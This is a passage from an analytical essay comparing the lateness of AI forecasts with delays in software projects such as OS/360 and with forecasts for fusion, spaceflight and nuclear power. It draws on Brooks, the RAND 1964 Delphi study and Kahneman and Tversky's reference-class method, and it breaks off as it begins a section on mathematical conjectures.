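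Early experiments also gave the speech researchers some idea of which part would be hard, whereas Papert's workers had no time for a comparable test. People tried to read sentences from spectrograms, pictures of how the frequencies in a sound change over time. When they identified the individual sounds from the picture alone, they were wrong about 25% of the time, even though they could name several possibilities for each. They then used a computer to look up words that matched their partial readings, chose the ones that made sense together, and identified 96% of the words. Nearly all the remaining mistakes confused "a" and "the". The experiments suggested that knowledge of the language could make up for unclear sounds, though they didn't prove that a machine could do the same, since people supplied the judgment. Harpy's grammar supplied such knowledge in a crude form.

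Five years also left time for failed attempts, whereas a one-summer plan has time for one attempt at most. Reddy estimated that the design choices for a speech system could combine in 1 million to 100 million ways. Most choices could be judged only in a complete system, so his team built systems it expected to throw away. It demonstrated Hearsay-I in June 1972 and Dragon in April 1974, then combined the best features of both in Harpy. On a wide range of tasks, Hearsay-I got 69% of sentences wrong and Dragon 51%. If the programme had lasted only two or three years, either one might have been its final result.

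Success was still far from certain in November 1975, when Reddy reported early results for Harpy on a small programming-language task at the workshop. Harpy got 80% to 100% of the training sentences right, but only 25% to 48% of the test sentences. Hearsay-II had no results yet. The team reached its goal near the end of the time available, as the students with outside deadlines tended to do.

ARPA also spread the risk. It planned to spend $15 million, and according to EBSCO, it opened the first two years to a fairly large number of teams and meant to continue with the four most promising. Harpy met the error limit, but Hearsay-II exceeded it with an error rate of 16%, HWIM fell short of the goals, and nobody tested the system that two other organisations built together. Most of these projects failed to meet the goals by 1976, as the planning fallacy would predict. ARPA's forecast was still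 right because the programme, like a whole research field, needed only one team to succeed. Its success is therefore weaker evidence that ARPA estimated well.

Newell shared in both the chess forecast of 1957, which was thirty years too early, and the speech plan of 1971. He may have learned from the missed date, since the chess forecast had expired only four years before the speech plan. That would count against the view that forecasters learn little from their errors, but the two tasks were very different. In 1971 Newell and eight colleagues could lower the target until they thought they had a good chance of hitting it, whereas nobody in 1957 could make the world chess champion easier to beat. Lowering the target showed good judgment about a goal five years away, but it doesn't tell us whether Newell would have given a better date for a goal he couldn't change.

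## Late software from OS/360 to the present

Most early AI systems were computer programs, and by the late 1960s large programs of every kind had a reputation for being late. If AI projects ran about as late as other software projects, their delays would need no explanation specific to AI.

### What programmers said at Garmisch

In October 1968, NATO's Science Committee brought more than fifty makers, users and teachers of software to Garmisch, West Germany. Naur and Randell published the discussions in *Software Engineering* (1969), largely in the speakers' own words.

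Edward David of Bell Laboratories said that estimates of effort were often accurate to within 10–30% for tasks similar to earlier ones, but were likely to be too low by a factor of 2.5 to 4 for tasks involving new software concepts. He was speaking from experience and gave no data. Another participant, Genuys, pointed out that people can't always tell beforehand which kind of task they have. Robert McClure said "It's research if it's different", even if the only difference is higher performance.

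McClure also had figures for three Fortran compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions) that the same group had written. The group's estimates became more reliable as it gained experience with the problem. So software estimators, like the weather forecasters Kahneman and Tversky single out, could learn from their errors when they repeated much the same job.

Software developers seldom got to do the same thing twice. A participant called Kinslow said that after 18 years in the business he would like to do so "just once". He had never seen an engineer build a bridge of unprecedented span from new materials for a new kind of traffic, but he thought IBM had done the equivalent with its operating systems. IBM committed to delivering one of them, TSS/360, within eighteen months, although the design used hardware that was not yet working. David and another participant, Fraser,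 wrote in a position paper that a basic cause of such trouble was combining research, development and production in a single project.

John Harr, also of Bell Laboratories, listed the stages that schedules left too little time for: gathering requirements, designing the program, testing its parts, putting them together, and retesting after changes. These stages make up nearly the whole job, and planners knew about all of them in advance.

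McClure offered a half-joking way to correct estimates. He listed thirteen statements that planners often make, such as that the project manager missed his last budget but has learned his lesson. Each one that applied added 10% to the cost and a month to the schedule, except that hiring a new team added 30% and six months. A project that matched all thirteen would cost 2.5 times its estimate and take eighteen months longer. This resembles an outside view, because the additions are based on the ways projects usually go wrong, but McClure gave no evidence for the percentages.

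Several people disputed that there was a crisis. Hastings, who worked with about fourteen large computer installations, complained of "an aura of gloom" and said his users were reasonably satisfied. Buxton said that 99% of computers worked tolerably well, though he worried about the rest. Kolence disliked the word "crisis" because only large systems were in great difficulty, while payroll programs, for example, were not. Ross replied that a man having a heart attack is in a crisis even if his arms and legs are fine. McClure thought software was late for the same reasons as research and development "in any line of business whatsoever". If he was right, AI should have been late too, because nearly all of it was research.

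*Dijkstra's Crisis*, a history of software engineering from 1968 to 1972, argues that later accounts have exaggerated the conference's scope and impact. The proceedings are good evidence of what some fifty specialists thought, but weaker evidence about the industry as a whole.

### OS/360

Much of the talk at Garmisch was about OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers. IBM announced the computers in 1964, and Frederick Brooks managed the development of OS/360 that year and the next. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he writes that it was late, needed more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate. More than 1,000 people worked on it at the peak, including clerks and machine operators, and it probably took 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966.

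The delay to the first release was shorter than this suggests. In an extract from the book in the magazine Datamation, Brooks (1974) reproduces a February 1965 status report that lists 31 December 1965 as the release date for the smallest versions of several components, including the assembler and the Fortran and Cobol compilers. IBM released an early version of OS/360 with these components in the first quarter of 1966. The wait from the April 1964 announcement was about 24 months instead of 21, or 14% longer.

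Brooks says that OS/360 did not perform very well until several releases after the first. Some of the trouble therefore appeared as poor quality instead of further delay. Similarly, the Harpy team met its deadline for speech understanding with a restrictive grammar. Brooks warns that unless managers cut a late task openly or reschedule it, it will be "silently trimmed by hasty design and incomplete testing".

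The size of the cost overrun is less clear. According to the website History of Computer Communications, an internal report estimated that programming System/360 would cost $125 million, at a time when IBM was spending $10 million a year on programming. At Garmisch, David quoted IBM's head, T. J. Watson, as saying that OS/360 had cost over $50 million a year during its preparation. Four years at that rate would come to $200 million, or 1.6 times the estimate. This is less than Brooks's "several times", so he was probably using a different estimate.

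The often-quoted figure of $5 billion is for the whole System/360 line, according to IBM. AIwire (2014) reports that IBM had originally planned to spend $675 million on factories, hardware and software, which would make the final cost about seven times the plan, though the two totals may not cover the same things. AIwire also reports that the line took three years to deliver, but about seven including all the software.

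### Brooks's explanation

Brooks begins with programmers' optimism. People who work with wood or paint expect trouble, because wood splits and paint smears. Programmers work almost entirely with ideas, so they expect few difficulties, but their ideas are faulty and their programs therefore have bugs. People who schedule a large program assume that each of its many tasks will take only as long as it should, the same mistake that Kahneman and Tversky described in a building project two years later.

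Brooks's best evidence comes from Charles Portman, a software manager at the British computer manufacturer ICL. Portman's teams took about twice as long as planned on each job, even though experienced people had carefully estimated several hundred subtasks. He had the teams keep daily logs, which showed that they spent only half the working week on programming and debugging. Machine breakdowns, meetings, paperwork, illness and short unrelated jobs took up the rest and accounted for the entire error. The teams had estimated the work correctly but assumed they could spend all their working time on it. The students in the tutorial experiment made a similar mistake.

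Brooks also cites studies of government contractors on large development projects, who revised their estimates every two weeks. Before an activity started, the estimates hardly changed, however wrong they were. Once it was under way, the contractors steadily reduced the estimates that were too long but left those that were too short almost unchanged until about three weeks before the scheduled end. A manager who relied on their reports would have learned of most delays too late to do much about them.

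Brooks recommended spending a third of the schedule on planning, a sixth on writing code, a quarter on testing the parts and a quarter on testing the whole system. Few of the projects he examined had set aside half the schedule for testing, but most spent half their time on it. Many were on schedule until they began testing the whole system.

Brooks blamed late software on pressure from customers as well as honest error. Managers had little data to defend their estimates, so they often gave the date the customer wanted, and he thought this was much more common in software than in other engineering. At Garmisch, Buxton complained that salesmen disguised research projects as ordinary production jobs. Software sellers have an incentive to promise too much, as AI researchers do when they need a grant, so we can't use late software to determine how much of AI's lateness came from optimism alone.

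### Adding people to a late project

Managers often respond to a delay by adding staff. Brooks argues that the usual unit of effort, the "man-month", misleads them into treating people and months as interchangeable. They are interchangeable when workers don't need to communicate, as in picking cotton. In programming, new people need training, and everyone has to coordinate with others. A group of $n$ people contains

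$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs. Ten people form 45 pairs and fifty form 1,225, so a group five times as large has about 27 times as many pairs. If every pair had to talk for an hour a week, each member of the smaller group would spend 9 hours a week talking, and each member of the larger group 49.

Having every pair of workers talk to each other is the worst case, because good organisation can make most of those conversations unnecessary. Alan Perlis suggested at Garmisch that 120 people could work in three levels, with nobody talking to more than about eight others. That requires at most about 480 working pairs out of a possible 7,140.

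Brooks states what he calls Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." In his main example, three people have four months for a job of 12 person-months, and they take two months to reach the milestone planned for the end of the first month. If the planners misjudged only that part, 9 person-months of work remain. The manager would need 4.5 people to finish on time, so he adds two to the original three. One of the original three spends the third month training the newcomers while the other two continue with the job, which leaves 7 person-months of work for five people in the last month. They also have to divide the work again, which wastes some of what they have done, and allow more time for testing. Brooks concludes that they will finish just as late as if the manager had added nobody.

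That conclusion depends on extra work for which he gives no figures. The original three people would finish at the end of the fifth month. If training were the only extra work, the team of five would finish the remaining work in 1.4 months, 4.4 months into the project and slightly earlier than the original three. Adding people would delay the project only if dividing up the work and extra testing took more than 3 person-months.

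The law is even less convincing if the planners underestimated the whole job by half. After two months, 18 person-months of work would remain, and the original team would finish at the end of month eight. Suppose the manager adds six people and all three experienced members stop work for a month to train them. The nine could then finish at the end of month five. To delay the project, the additions would have to use up more than another 27 person-months of effort, which is more than the true size of the whole job. Brooks admits that he is "oversimplifying outrageously". The law is most plausible near the end of a project, when newcomers have little time to make up for the work lost to training them.

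Later research has mostly tested a different claim, that each person produces less in a larger team. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) discusses a study of 58 open-source projects with more than 30,000 contributors, in which the average contribution fell as the number of developers rose. It also presents the opposing case, that output can grow faster than the team. Gote, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, investigated why studies with similar methods and data disagree. Their models consistently linked larger teams to lower individual productivity, according to *Oops!... I did it again* (2025). *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) reviews earlier work, including a study that found team size had a moderate negative influence. Another study found higher productivity where a few developers did most of the work and others contributed occasionally.

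These results don't establish Brooks's law. If a team grows from ten people to twenty and each produces 30% less, the team still produces 40% more. Under the law, total output falls when people join a late project, and comparing large and small teams can't show whether this happens. The law also applies only to people who have to work together. The speech understanding teams that ARPA funded could work largely independently, so adding a team didn't slow the others.

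### How large the overruns are

The best-known figure for software overruns is the average cost overrun of 189% that the Standish Group, a consultancy, reported in 1994. Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, give several reasons to doubt it.

The figure apparently covers only "challenged" projects, which finished but missed their budget, schedule or specification. It leaves out the 16% that succeeded. Standish also described it inconsistently, sometimes as an overrun of 189% and sometimes as a cost of 189% of the estimate, which would be an overrun of 89%. When Jørgensen and Moløkken recalculated the average from Standish's own breakdown, they got close to 89%. The sample may also have been biased, because Standish asked executives to "share failure stories". When the researchers asked how it had chosen the projects, Standish replied that telling them would be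 like giving away its business. They show that nobody outside Standish can check the figure, but they don't claim to have proved it wrong.

Standish's later averages were much lower, at 142% for 1996, 69% for 1998, 45% for 2000 and 43% for 2002. The industry seems unlikely to have improved so quickly. InfoQ reports that Standish's founder, Jim Johnson, was concerned about the fall from 189% to 142%, and that the company left the 1996 survey unpublished while it investigated.

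Surveys from 1984, 1988 and 1992 found average cost overruns of 34%, 33% and 33%. These averages included successful projects, but only 16% of Standish's projects succeeded, so including them can't explain the gap between these averages and Standish's. Moløkken and Jørgensen's *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* put the usual average overrun at 30–40% and found that 60–80% of projects overran their effort or schedule. The newest survey that Jørgensen and Moløkken mention, of British projects in 2002–2003, found that costs overran by 18% on average and that 15% of projects finished under budget. Moløkken-Østvold (2004) found that overruns were likely to be larger for public clients and suggested that flexible methods, which build a system in stages, might reduce them.

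Averages like these can hide a few enormous overruns, and they may leave out projects that never finished. Project Smart's copy of the Standish report, *Chaos Report* (2014), gives cancellation rates of 22% to 37%, depending on company size, and 94 restarts for every 100 projects. Those numbers come from the same doubtful sample, but Seymour Fox similarly recalled that about 40% of curriculum teams never finished.

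Brian Randell, who co-edited the Garmisch proceedings, told The Register (2008) that the biggest change since 1968 was the growth of packaged software, which has many customers and has improved by evolution. He still saw huge problems in software built for a single customer. A later retrospective, *Fifty Years of Software Engineering*, says that some large projects of this kind still have problems like those of 1968. This fits David's distinction between familiar and novel work, because the maker of a package can improve last year's version, while a team working for one customer often has to start from scratch.

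### Software and AI schedules compared

The figures for software don't all measure the same thing, but together they give a rough sense of scale. In another case, Univac announced the operating system OS/7 in November 1971 for delivery in March 1973 but didn't release it until January 1974.

| Case | What the ratio measures | Actual ÷ planned |
|---|---|---|
| OS/360, first release | Time since announcement | 1.14 |
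| Research surveys, 1984–1992 | Average cost | 1.3 |
| OS/7 | Time since announcement | 1.6 |
| Portman's teams at ICL | Time for each job | 2 |
| Software with new concepts, according to David | Effort | 2.5–4 |
| Simon's chess forecast | Time | 4 |

On this scale, the chess forecast was much worse than a typical software estimate, which was too low by tens of per cent. But people remember Simon's forecast because it failed, so comparing it with an average is unfair. It was also about something new, and David thought errors of up to a factor of four were normal for new kinds of software. The ratio for chess is therefore too small to show that anything particular to AI caused the error.

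However, David was talking about effort, not time. A manager can often meet a fourfold increase in effort partly by hiring, so the delay would usually be less than fourfold. The worst cases in AI also far exceed his range. Dostert's forecast for machine translation was probably out by a factor of five to nine, and the Summer Vision Project's August goal by a factor of more than 200.

AI and other software projects shared some causes of delay. Parts that work separately can fail together, and nobody can test every combination. Brooks estimated that a program costs at least three times as much when it must work as a component of a larger system. Papert's summer workers faced this problem when they had to combine programs for finding regions and recognising shapes, and Reddy's speech team could judge most of its design choices only in a complete system. Apparent progress also misled planners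 in both fields. Brooks observed that code is "90% finished" for half the time it takes to write. Bar-Hillel had made much the same complaint about translation programs that settled sixteen words out of twenty.

The main difference is that most software teams knew a method that would work. Their specifications were often poor, and David complained that there was often no way to state precisely what a program was supposed to do. But before OS/360, users of an older IBM computer, the 7090, had run a simpler operating system satisfactorily for years. OS/360 was much larger, but its developers could make it work by finding and fixing faults, and by 1974 Brooks described it as quite reliable. By contrast, Georgetown's translation system still needed human correction after eight years because nobody knew how to supply the knowledge it lacked.

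A correction based on late software would therefore have helped only AI teams that already had a working method. The builders of Deep Thought had one in 1990, when they hoped to beat the world chess champion in two years. Multiplying that estimate by four would have given eight years, close to the seven they took. Multiplying the Summer Vision Project's two months by four would have moved its deadline only to early 1967, when nobody had a method for recognising everyday objects.

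## Forecasts for fusion, spaceflight and nuclear power beside those for AI

Most late software projects at least had a method that would work, so to judge forecasts about problems nobody knew how to solve, we need to compare them with forecasts for other ambitious technologies of the same years. Simon made the comparison himself in a passage of his 1957 speech that Conversable Economist reproduces, saying he did not aim to shock his audience, if that was even possible in "an age of nuclear fission and prospective interplanetary travel". His listeners had some reason to think that hard technical results came quickly, since physicists had built the atomic bomb in about three years and Sputnik had gone into orbit six weeks before the speech.

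### Fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, whereas existing nuclear power stations use fission, which splits heavy ones. In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that within two decades someone would find a controlled way to release fusion energy. He added that this would solve the world's energy problems for ever, so he evidently had a useful source of power in mind.

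How late Bhabha's forecast was depends on what counts as fulfilling it. In 1991, 36 years after the forecast, the JET machine in Oxfordshire produced more than a megawatt of controlled fusion power for a couple of seconds. The National Ignition Facility in California reached ignition on 5 December 2022, 67 years after the forecast, when a fuel pellet hit with 2.05 megajoules of laser light released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. By October 2026 no fusion plant was supplying electricity. If Bhabha meant fusion as a source of electricity, as he probably did, the wait is already more than 3.5 times as long as he forecast. Simon's chess forecast was out by a factor of about four.

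Fusion researchers often reply that their dates depended on funding they never received. The best evidence is a plan that the US Energy Research and Development Administration published in 1976, which gave a schedule for each of five levels of spending. With the most money, a demonstration power plant would run in 1990. Smaller budgets moved the date to 1993, 1998 or 2005, and the planners thought a roughly flat budget might never produce one. Spending rose for a few years, then fell through the 1980s to less than the lowest of the five levels. The program never got the funding that the dates assumed, so the missed dates don't show that the forecast was wrong.

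That is a fair defence of the 1976 plan, but not of fusion forecasts in general. Kahneman and Tversky list "conditionality" among the causes of overconfidence, meaning that experts adopt unstated assumptions, such as normal operating conditions, and forget that these may fail. The American planners stated their assumptions, whereas Bhabha did not mention a budget.

Even with more money, the programme might not have met the 1976 dates, either. In the early 1980s experimenters found that the hot gas in their machines lost heat faster when they heated it strongly. In 1982 a German team found a way of running the machine that recovered part of the loss. The planners could not have allowed for either discovery, so they look like unknown unknowns. A better-funded programme would presumably have met the problem sooner, but would still have had to solve it.

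Well-funded projects have been late too. The National Ignition Facility's builders finished it in 2009 and aimed for ignition by the end of September 2012. They needed almost fourteen years instead of three and a half, again about four times as long. ITER, a much larger experiment that seven partners, including the European Union, China and the United States, are building in France, has had four main schedules:

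| Schedule set in | First experiments | Years away | Full fusion fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 | – |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 | 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 | 2039 |

ITER's first experiments were no closer in 2024 than in 2006. The table slightly overstates the delay, because the newest schedule starts with a more complete machine. The project blames the pandemic, faulty parts and the difficulty of assembling components made on three continents. Builders can anticipate problems of this kind, so ITER fits the planning fallacy better than fusion research as a whole.

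Private fusion companies now give earlier dates. Commonwealth Fusion Systems in Massachusetts, one of the best funded, once expected its test reactor to be running in 2025. It later said the reactor would get more energy out of the fuel than is put in by 2027.

### Spaceflight

On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out. The country had made only one human spaceflight, which lasted fifteen minutes, and NASA, the US space agency, took another year to decide how the astronauts would get to the lunar surface. Apollo 11 achieved the goal in July 1969, five months before the deadline.

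Apollo's engineers knew the physics and had several routes that looked workable. They also had money. NASA's share of federal spending passed 4% in the mid-1960s. The deadline included a margin too. Robert Seamans, then a senior NASA official, later recalled that a draft of Kennedy's speech promised a Moon landing in 1967, and that the agency asked for "the end of the decade" instead. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a test and stopped crewed flights for about twenty months, so NASA would have missed the date in the draft.

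Kahneman and Tversky say that such margins are rarely adequate. NASA's margin was barely adequate, and the agency had set it because it wanted room to manoeuvre, not because of records of how late other programmes had been.

In September 1969 a group under Vice-President Spiro Agnew offered President Nixon several programmes that would end with people on Mars. Wernher von Braun, who had led the design of the Moon rocket, told the group that a crew could leave in November 1981 and land in August 1982. Nixon turned down the Mars plans and approved the space shuttle in 1972, and nobody has yet gone to Mars.

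The wait has already lasted more than four times as long as von Braun forecast, though nobody has tested whether NASA could have met his date with the money. NASA met one target on time and missed the next by decades, and the clearest difference between the two was political support.

AI researchers can less often blame missed forecasts on a lack of funding. The US government cut its support for machine translation only after the ALPAC report of 1966, seven years after the latest date in Dostert's forecast. A bigger grant in 1957 could not have bought Simon a computer as fast as Deep Blue.

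### Nuclear power

Fission power developed much more quickly than fusion. Britain opened a full-sized nuclear power station at Calder Hall in October 1956, fourteen years after physicists in Chicago ran the first reactor. Calder Hall was already under construction when Bhabha spoke in 1955, and he may have expected fusion to go from experiment to power station about as quickly.

Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, made the best-known forecast about nuclear power in September 1954, when he told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". His son later said that Strauss had meant fusion, which the commission was then studying in secret. Others point out that Strauss did not mention fusion and that his listeners took him to mean the fission reactors then under development. The remark is a poor test of forecasting because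 its subject is disputed, Strauss gave no date beyond the next generation, and many engineers at the time expected nuclear electricity to cost more than electricity from coal at first.

Official forecasts of capacity are easier to check, and they erred in both directions. In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission expected the United States to have 40 gigawatts of nuclear power by 1980, and the country had about 52. After a boom in orders, the commission expected roughly 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but there were 104. In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency forecast about 4,450 gigawatts worldwide for 2000, but actual capacity was about 350.

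Kahneman and Tversky gave the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 as another example of a forecasting problem without a useful record of similar cases. But forecasters did have a record of American electricity use, which had been doubling about every ten years, and they assumed this would continue. Growth slowed sharply after the oil crisis of 1973, and utilities cancelled their reactor orders. The forecasters were wrong because they relied too much on past data, rather than because they neglected it.

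The planning fallacy fits reactor construction much better. The US Energy Information Administration found that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost about three times as much as planned. Finland's Olkiluoto 3, begun in 2005 and due in 2009, started regular production in 2023, so construction took about four and a half times as long as planned. Japanese companies, which had been building reactors continuously for decades, built two at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in about four years each, finishing them in the 1990s.

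Olkiluoto's designers knew how to build a reactor, but their schedule was off by a larger factor than Simon's. A fourfold error in a date therefore isn't evidence that the forecaster lacked a method.

### The RAND forecasts of 1964

The cases so far come from different people, who chose their own wording and often had something to sell. It is fairer to compare forecasts for AI and other technologies from a single exercise that used the same questions. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) contains such forecasts. Gordon and Helmer worked with RAND, a Californian research institute that advised the US Air Force, and assembled six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Of the 82 participants, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. The outsiders included Dennis Gabor, the inventor of holography, and the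 science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart:

1. The panel members suggested developments that they thought possible within fifty years.
2. For each development, they divided 100% among several periods according to when they thought it would happen. From this Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each person thought it had a 50% chance of having happened.
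3. They saw where the panel agreed. If their own date fell outside the range that most colleagues had given, they could explain why.
4. They saw those explanations and gave new dates.

The panel's forecast is the median date, with half of the answers before it and half after. Gordon and Helmer also report the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers. They list events in order of their medians, so if they print no date for an event, its median must lie between the dates printed for the events just before and after it. The last column below is the actual wait from 1964 divided by the forecast wait.

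| Event | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI* | | | |
| Automatic translation | 1971–75 | 1997 | 3–5 |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–79 | About 2016 | 3.5–5 |
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 2023 or later | 2.3 or more |
| *Other computing* | | | |
| Automated searching of legal information | 1974–79 | 1973 | 0.6–0.9 |
| *Space* | | | |
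| Global communication satellites | 1968 | 1969 | 1.3 |
| Crewed Moon landing and return | 1968–70 | 1969 | 0.8–1.3 |
| Permanent base on the Moon | By 1984 | Not yet | More than 3.1 |
| Crewed Mars landing | By 1990 | Not yet | More than 2.4 |
| Rocket propellant made on the Moon | 1990 | Not yet | More than 2.4 |
| *Energy* | | | |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | Not yet | More than 2.8 |

The AI outcomes involve some judgment. The first translation date is for AltaVista's Babel Fish, and the second is for the introduction of neural networks in Google's translation service, which made its output much more grammatical. The IQ date is the least certain. In 2023 a psychologist gave ChatGPT the verbal parts of a standard test and estimated its verbal IQ at 155, but questions with diagrams were harder for such systems. Their training data may also have included similar questions. The table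 omits forecasts too loosely worded to score, such as "widespread use of automatic decision making" in management, which the automation panel expected by 1979.

The AI forecasts were badly wrong, but so were those for fusion and for everything in space after the first Moon landing. The ratios for those fusion and space forecasts will keep rising until the events happen. Nothing in the table suggests that experts in 1964 were worse at predicting dates for AI than for other things nobody had done, but ten events are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

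The forecasts for events already under way were much more accurate. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the space panel agreed closely about the next fifteen years, and attributed this to the "rather firm timetable" that its members expected to keep. They kept to it as far as the Moon landing. Legal searching also needed no new idea, because a computer could look for words in stored text, and the LEXIS service began selling this to lawyers in 1973. The automation panel's forecast for text search was right or slightly too late, but its forecast for machine translation was far too early.

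The wording of a question could also move the answers by years. The IQ item began as a question about computers becoming the most significant intelligence on Earth. Gordon and Helmer replaced it with a question about a machine that "comprehends" IQ tests and scores above 150, and the median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. After they explained that comprehension meant only responding to printed questions, the median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

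### How sure the panels were

Three of the panels also gave the year by which they were 90% confident an event would have happened. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year they gave for a 50% chance. Applying this ratio gives a 90% date of about 2004 for fusion and about 2011 for the IQ machine. If the same ratio applied to every event in the table, seven of the ten had not happened even by their 90% date. With well-calibrated forecasters, about one in ten would have been that late. The table is not a random sample, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

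The repeated questionnaires may have made this worse. The gap between the quartiles typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original size between the first and last answers to a question. Some of the narrowing came from clearer wording and from hearing other people's reasons. But the panel members learned hardly anything new about the world in those months, and moving towards the group's median can bring people into closer agreement without making them more accurate.

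Several events were put to more than one panel, and two of them allow a rough but inconclusive test of whether people are more optimistic about their own field. For the use of a direct link between brain and computer to extend human intelligence, the automation panel's median was 2010 and the science panel's was 2020, as the planning fallacy would predict. But opinions varied enormously, with the automation panel's quartiles at 1985 and 2600. For translation, the science panel gave the earlier date, but the automation panel was dating a stricter version that required correct grammar.

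The weapons panel's forecasts are relevant to the argument about money for fusion because its members gave two dates for each weapon, one assuming that things went on as they were and one assuming a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, they thought a crash programme would cut the wait by at least half. If lack of money has doubled the wait for fusion, the 71 years since Bhabha's forecast would count as about 35, which is still well over the 20 he predicted. The panel was guessing about weapons, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a shortage of money would have to be extreme to explain the whole delay.

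### Later assessments

Later assessments of these forecasts reached quite different conclusions. In *Delphi Assessment*, a report for RAND, Sackman (1974) called the conventional Delphi method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, from an international research institute in Austria, argues that even inaccurate long-range forecasts can be useful if they help people separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. The RAND study did this fairly well for space, where the panel agreed closely about the near future and much less about the rest. It did this less well for fusion, where the upper quartile of the panel's forecasts was 2000.

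RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) says that many of the 1964 predictions came true, including those about artificial organs and oral contraceptives. The contraceptive pill was easy to predict because American doctors had been able to prescribe it since 1960. Counting successes can make almost any list of predictions look accurate if the count ignores dates and includes things that already existed.

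In *The Year 2000* (1967), the former RAND strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) discusses a study in which Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable success, to 5, for something like "What were they thinking?" About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning that their average rating was 2 or lower. The best-rated included the pervasive use of computers in business, and the worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

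Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on which the list was based. That could mean they expected 90–95 of the innovations to arrive, or only that they thought each had a good chance. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book has a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. This means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or chances between 17% and 83%. If the second list was less likely than the first, they must have given everything on the first list a chance above 83%, which would make them very overconfident.

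Muehlhauser cautions that nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same 100 items, so we can't tell whether Kahn and Wiener did better or worse than their contemporaries. He adds that some of the forecasts were hard to score, such as one about new techniques for keeping fit. The assessment measures whether things happened by 2000, not how late they were, so it can't give a ratio to compare with the one for chess.

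Albright's panel judged about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications accurate, but fewer than half of those in other fields. This fits the success of legal searching in the 1964 study. People who forecast more and faster computing were often right, but AI forecasters also had to guess what that computing would be enough to do.

### Choosing a reference class for the chess forecast

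An outside view of Simon's chess forecast would start from a class of similar cases, and the result would differ greatly depending on which of the technologies above was used. Kahneman and Tversky describe choosing a class as a trade-off. A broad class contains enough cases to show how outcomes vary, but they may have little in common with the new case. A narrow class allows a more natural comparison, but the new case could easily fall outside the range it covers. In 1957 the narrow class for chess, predictions about intelligent machines, was almost empty.

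Their five-step correction, which moves an intuitive estimate towards the class average, shows how much depends on this. Suppose, with invented figures, that comparable technical results had taken 30 years on average, and that the correlation between forecasts and outcomes was .3. Simon's intuitive estimate was 10 years. The corrected estimate is

$$30 + 0.3 \times (10 - 30) = 24$$

years, which gives 1981. That is much better than 1967, but sixteen years short of Deep Blue's victory. Changing only the class average gives:

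| Reference class | Class average (years) | Corrected estimate (years) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The atomic bomb | 3 | 5 | 1962 |
| Apollo | 8 | 9 | 1966 |
| Invented mixed class | 30 | 24 | 1981 |
| Fusion, if it had arrived in 2026 | 71 | 53 | 2010 |

The forecaster would have needed a class with an average of about 53 years to reach the right answer, 1997. The correlation matters less than the choice of class. With the mixed class, raising the correlation from 0 to .6 moves the forecast twelve years, from 1987 to 1975, whereas the dates in the table span 48 years.

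The procedure would at least have discouraged confidence in a single date. Kahneman and Tversky give a second formula, for the range within which the outcome should fall. If the range for the class has width $c$ and the correlation is $\rho$, the range for the individual case has width

$$c\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

With a correlation of .3, the range is still 95% of its original width. If 90% of the cases in the mixed class had taken between 5 and 80 years, the forecaster would still have needed a range about 72 years wide for chess.

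Most of the table uses information that was not available when Simon spoke. Apollo did not yet exist, and Bhabha's forecast had eighteen years left to run. A true average for fusion still can't be calculated, because nobody knows how long it will take. Leaving out unfinished cases makes the average too short, but a forecaster who includes them can count only the time they have taken so far.

This would have been a serious problem in 1957. Long waits were on record, since Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer in the 1830s and nobody built a working one until the 1940s. But a forecaster would more naturally have used recent projects, and any project begun after the Second World War and finished by 1957 had taken at most twelve years. Based on those projects, the same correction could not have predicted a computer chess champion later than about 1969.

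## Open mathematical problems and the statistics of late solutions

A mathematical conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but haven't proved. Conjectures are useful for studying late results because the goal stays fixed and a proof seldom depends on budgets or suppliers. Even so, the time needed to prove them varies widely. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists several well-known cases, including the Adams conjecture, which Daniel Quillen proved after 8 years, the Weil conjectures, which took 24 years, the Burnside conjecture, which took 60, and the Heawood conjecture, which took 78.

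When waits vary this much, even forecasters free of wishful thinking can give dates that are usually too early, because of the shape of the distribution and which point of it they report.

### The most likely date and the median date

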